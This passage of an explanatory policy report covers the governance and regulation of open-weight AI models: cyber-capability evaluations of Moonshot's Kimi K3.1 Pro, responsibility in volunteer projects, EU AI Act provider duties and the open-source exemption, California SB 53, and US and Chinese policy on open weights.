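Moonshot took more precautions with K3.1 Pro in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but the released version was still much better at hacking than K3, which had solved only 33.3%.

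AISI published its own results, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December, about five weeks after the weights were released, when nobody could withdraw them. AISI found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had done so before.

The lag between the release of a closed model and an open-weight equivalent still gives defenders some warning. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5.

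Smaller groups can test a model once its weights are public. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers, where no outside filter blocked requests, and published the logs. The comparison is useful for people who plan to run the weights themselves. However, the model's reasoning was on in Moonshot's service and off on the other servers, so any difference in results can't be attributed to the filter alone.

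Running such tests needn't be very expensive. The government testers allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attack on the simulated network, or 1 billion for ten attempts. At the prices Willison found for K3, ten attempts would cost between $3,000 and $15,000, depending on how many of the tokens the model wrote. A volunteer project could raise that much. It is harder to find the specialists needed to build a realistic network of about 20 machines and judge the results. Government institutes have such specialists, but they have more reason to test a model near the frontier than a small Polish one. EleutherAI may be able to help some smaller developers through its Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, which it runs with FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit.

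### Many reviewers, but who is responsible?

Supporters of open projects argue that more people looking at the work will find more of its faults. Phang and colleagues quote the open-source saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If each of 300 people has an independent 1% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 95%. Outsiders may also report problems that employees would rather not raise.

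But not everyone with access to the code reviews it. If all but ten of 300 people assume that someone else has checked, the chance of finding the flaw falls to under 10%. Haese and Peukert give the example of OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic. Anyone could read its code, but in 2014 a serious flaw revealed how few resources its maintainers had.

Finding a flaw in a model also does less good than finding one in ordinary software. OpenSSL's users wanted the repair because the flaw put them at risk. Someone who uses a model to attack other people has no reason to install a safer version. Public review therefore helps most before release, when Marin's experiments are visible but most companies' models are not.

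EleutherAI's staff answer for its libraries, and Marin assigns each issue to one person, so critics go too far if they conclude that nobody in an open project is responsible. But there is a gap in responsibility for the finished model. A volunteer who did her own task well may have had no say in the release, and a project without formal members can't easily discipline whoever did have a say. Whether any of them are legally responsible is a separate question.

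### Foundations, elections and disclosure

A foundation can own a project's name, receive grants, employ staff and hire outside testers. EleutherAI gained most of these abilities when it became a non-profit. A foundation can also keep a sponsor from taking over the name or changing the rules on its own. But it can delay a release only if it already controls the weights. It may also hesitate to offend the company that lends it chips.

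Elected boards would give volunteers more influence. The developers of the programming language Python, for example, elect a steering council. An AI model project would have to decide who can vote. If everyone on SpeakLeash's chat server voted, passive members could outvote active ones by 35 to 1. If only regular contributors voted, a sponsor with dozens of full-time employees on the project could dominate. A board would also respond slowly to an alarming test result, so it would do better to set the release rules in advance and give one person the power to stop a release that breaks them.

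Haese and Peukert want governments to focus less on whether technology is open and more on who controls it. They propose that projects disclose who maintains the core, how they settle disputes and how quickly they fix security flaws. Governments could ask for evidence of independent participation before buying the technology. Haese and Peukert warn that companies sometimes publish code to avoid scrutiny, and a company could publish a governance statement for the same reason.

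A project could state before training who can delay the release, who will pay for tests and which results would stop the release. This would take very little effort and let volunteers see what they are joining, though it wouldn't give anyone a vote. In 2021 EleutherAI publicly described a model it would refuse to release, but it didn't name anyone with the authority to refuse.

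## How the law treats volunteers and companies that release models

Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties for a published model fall on its "provider", the person or organisation that develops the model, or has others develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties apply even if the provider gives the model away or is based outside the EU.

### What a provider must do

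The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B, at 4.75 × 10²³, would probably count, but INTELLECT-1, at about 6 × 10²², wouldn't. The Commission revised the figure after a public consultation because it decided that some of its original examples, smaller models that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, didn't represent what the Act should cover.

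The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties unless they have "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

| Duty | Ordinary release | Free and open-source release | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the regulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
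| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and explain its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The provider can keep the training data secret, so the Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative does. The Commission says the two copyright-related duties still apply because of this secrecy, since the weights reveal little about the texts used in training.

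### Where systemic risk begins

At the prices used earlier for Covenant-72B, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million, far more than volunteers can raise. Training the largest models of 2025 took almost 50 times as many operations.

A provider that expects to pass the threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training starts. It can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards make the model safe enough to be exempt from the rules. The Commission can also place a smaller model with comparable abilities or impact in this category.

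Some of these duties fit open weights badly. Providers must protect a model from theft, but this protection has little use once anyone can download the weights. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a dangerous model, but the provider could only take down its own download page and could not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

Under the Commission's method of counting operations, strong small models can also stay below the threshold. A company that trains a small model on the output of a large one doesn't have to count the large model's own training. It does count the operations used to generate the new training text, unless that text is public. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a small model trained on a closed model's output, could therefore stay below the threshold even if the closed model was far above it.

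### Licences and payments that forfeit the exemption

The Commission's guidance rules out licences that ban commercial use, forbid sharing, or require large users to ask permission. Llama 3.1's licence fails because of its 700-million-user limit, and Kimi K3's fails because large hosts need a separate agreement. A licence can require users to credit the developer or share their own versions on the same terms. It can also ban dangerous uses, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

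Even with a suitable licence, a provider loses the exemption if people have to pay for the model in some way. The Commission gives several examples:

- academics can use the model for free but businesses must pay;
- users must buy support or maintenance to get access;
- the model is available only on the provider's own site, which charges users or shows them advertisements.

The provider can sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version, as long as the basic model stays free and fully usable. Sales between microenterprises, the EU's smallest category of business, don't count as charging money.

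If people must provide personal data to get a model, the Commission treats this like a payment, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A volunteer group that requires email addresses for downloads and later uses them for marketing could therefore lose the exemption.

This guidance shows providers how the Commission will enforce the Act, but it does not bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

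### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most volunteers change models that other people trained. The Commission regards them as providers only if they change a model significantly, which as a rule of thumb means training it with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

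A fine-tuner who passes the limit normally has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the fine-tuner must meet all the risk duties.

Volunteers can also become providers without training anything. If a developer clearly prohibits use of its model in the EU, but a group builds the model into an app and offers the app there anyway, the Commission would treat the group as the model's provider.

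### A volunteer group that starts to sell access

Take an invented group that fine-tunes an open-weight model with 100 billion weights. The developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion weights × 20 trillion tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the developer has the full set of duties whatever its licence. The group trains the model further on 1 billion tokens:

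6 × 100 billion weights × 1 billion tokens = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

The limit is a third of the operations used to train the original model, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The group has used less than a six-thousandth of that. It spent about $1,000 on training and would have to spend almost $7 million to reach the limit.

The group isn't a provider, so it doesn't need the open-source exemption and can't lose it through donations or sales. A group that trained its own base model, about the size of Covenant-72B, would have to be more careful about both.

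| What the group does | If it fine-tuned a company's model | If it trained its own base model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 | Not a provider | Provider with the exemption |
| Accepts donations | Not a provider | Keeps the exemption if people can download the model without donating |
| Sells hosted access but keeps the weights free | Not a provider | Keeps the exemption |
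| Sells hosted access to a new version and keeps its weights private | Not a provider | Loses the exemption for that version |

The guidance doesn't mention donations, so the second row follows from the general rule that nobody may have to pay for access.

Both groups face other rules when they sell access. The Act has separate duties for AI systems, such as a chatbot on a public website. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules have generally required that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A group selling access must also check whether the original licence allows it.

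### What changed in the summer of 2026

On the same day, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for every provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a volunteer foundation with almost no income, though the Commission has promised to be proportionate.

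Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act. This could be awkward for projects whose members have moved on, because someone must still write the summary of the training content. The Commission lets providers omit information about old training data that no longer exists, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

The EU also amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, which is Regulation 2026/1744 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 and gave the Commission's AI Office more power over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. It did not change the open-source exemption. The Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, which contains the exemption, marks no amendments.

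One new rule may affect volunteers who work on image generators. From 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers both systems designed for this purpose and those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards.

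### California's much higher thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Threshold | Operations | Approximate chip cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | $170,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $17 million |
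| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | $170 million |

Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much compute to come under the Californian law. The law also has a separate category for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main duties. All developers covered by the law must post a report before offering a new model to others and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk.

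Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the law's compute total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, so if a company has already used 10²⁶ operations, a volunteer's version is above the threshold before she starts. But the duties fall on whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, which describes the company much better than a volunteer who spends $1,000 adjusting its weights. A volunteer group would also have to grow enormously to pass the revenue threshold, unless it belonged to a large company.

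### The American debate over Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 set off a debate in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already warned the government about the risks of strong ones, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

Contracts with Chinese developers, such as the ones K3's licence requires of large hosts, would be easier to block than downloads. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, for its doubts that courts would allow a ban on downloads. But the Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology deals with companies from "foreign adversary" countries that it considers a security risk.

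On 24 July, companies that benefit from open weights published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They asked the government to pay for shared datasets and tests, give start-ups and researchers more compute, and avoid "premature restrictions". The letter never mentions China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026), but Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open weights.

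It began with 25 signatories, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, and had more than 270 by 3 August. Most had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent them out, and Meta and Mistral publish their own models. Perplexity and Replit sell products that cost less to run when good models are free. EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, whose interest has more to do with their missions, also signed.

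Companies that sell access to closed models had the opposite incentive, since a crackdown would remove some of their cheapest competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google later did, but Anthropic isn't on the early August list of signatories. OpenAI had warned about Chinese models, but a company can worry about those and still want to publish its own, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

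A signatory's interest doesn't make its argument wrong. The letter is right that outsiders can't properly check a closed model and that defenders need capable models too. It also acknowledges that nobody can take back published weights or easily trace altered copies. Its comparison with open-source software is weaker because attackers have no reason to install a safer version of a model.

The letter's supporters got no law protecting open weights, but there doesn't appear to have been a general ban either. American hosts kept selling access to K3, and in August Microsoft, Amazon and Google were discussing revenue-sharing with Moonshot, so they probably didn't expect an immediate ban. It is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed to this outcome. Harrell's legal doubts and American companies' demand for cheap models may have mattered just as much.

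### Three bills in Congress

By December, attention in Congress had moved to the most advanced models in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws such as California's.

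| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the regulator blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release | The developer can't publish the weights until it has approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The developer may fear being sued over copies it can't control |

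The last column is an inference from the general rules. The power to block a model matters most before its weights are public, so MONITOR would give the government its most effective control over open models. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so companies with frontier models already face something similar.

Liability under the SAFE AI Act could discourage open releases more than closed ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights could be sued over a copy that it can't fix and that someone else may have stripped of safeguards. The effect would depend largely on whether the final law still holds the original developer responsible after someone else fine-tunes the model.

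Small projects seem unlikely to be the main targets of these laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, set requirements that rose with the size of the developer, and Franklin said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The laws would affect volunteers mostly by leading companies to withhold some models.

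### China's draft export controls

Many volunteers start from Chinese models, so they also depend on what Beijing allows. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or APIs.

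The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so anyone who has downloaded Qwen or Kimi could keep working with it. But the developer of an unreleased model might need a licence to publish its weights if the model used a listed technology. Open-source exports would get a simpler licensing procedure, and the commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

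Even a simple procedure would let the government delay or refuse a release, and a developer might hold back its best model to avoid the risk. The proposal hasn't stopped releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

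The Chinese and American rules could both constrain volunteers, including those in other countries. China might restrict the export of a strong model while the United States restricted its import, and a volunteer in Poland or Indonesia would have no say in either decision.

### Who gains from open-source exemptions

The EU's open-source exemption mainly helps groups that train their own base models with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, such as research institutes, non-profits and start-ups. Volunteers who fine-tune models don't need it unless they use a very large amount of compute, because the rules don't otherwise apply to them.

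Compliance costs can weigh heavily on small non-profits. Suppose, hypothetically, that the documentation and an EU representative cost €100,000 a year. A non-profit with a budget of €150,000 would have to spend two-thirds of it on compliance and might not release the model at all. A company with €1 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of that revenue.

A large company gains little money from the exemption, but it may value the privacy. It can publish the weights of a medium-sized model under the MIT licence without documenting how it trained and tested the model. Projects like Marin already publish their experiments, so this privacy matters much less to them. The exemption therefore spares companies the disclosures that outsiders would find most useful, and gives them a reason to call a product open.

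The French consultancy inno3 warns that the Act's loose definition invites "open washing", in which a company claims to be open while restricting what users can do. The Commission's guidance partly addresses this criticism, because a licence like Llama's no longer qualifies. But inno3 is also concerned about training data, and a company can still get the exemption while keeping its data secret, as long as it publishes a summary.

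Legislators could protect volunteers more directly by basing exemptions on size. California's law comes close to this with its compute and revenue thresholds. A large company can't escape the law by publishing weights, and a small group doesn't have to work out whether its sign-up form counts as a payment. But a start-up with investors' money and few sales could train a dangerous model and still fall below a revenue threshold. California partly addresses this by applying some duties to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

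### Who answers for a model with many makers?

When people and organisations develop a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case and may sometimes choose the group itself. If BigScience released BLOOM today, the coordinator would probably be Hugging Face, which ran the project and had the final say. When someone else develops a model and uploads it to Hugging Face, that person is the provider and Hugging Face is only the host.

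A volunteer who corrected sentences or reported a bug would almost certainly not be a provider. The same should be true of someone who lent chips to train Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI organised the training and published the model under its own name.

The rule works less well for a group with no company, foundation or clear leader. Regulators would probably start with whoever controls the account that published the weights, even if that person was only carrying out a group vote. A hobby group might argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". But the Commission lists uploading a model to a public site as an example of putting it on the market, so this defence may not protect a group with sponsors or paid services.

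The Commission's guidance covers only duties under the AI Act, so anyone harmed by a model would have to sue under other laws. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. National negligence law may still apply, but a claimant would have to show who was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. That is difficult when hundreds of people shaped the model and someone outside the project later fine-tuned it.

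Open-source licences only partly protect those who release models from liability. MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim liability to the model's licensed users, but a bystander who never accepted the licence may not be bound by it. In some countries, members of an informal group can also be personally liable for what the group does. A foundation or company can shield them from many such claims, but usually not from claims over their own wrongdoing.

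A community project is safer if, before training begins, it chooses a legal entity to act as provider. That entity needs the power to delay any release it is legally responsible for. Otherwise a small foundation could face a fine over a model that its sponsor insisted on publishing.
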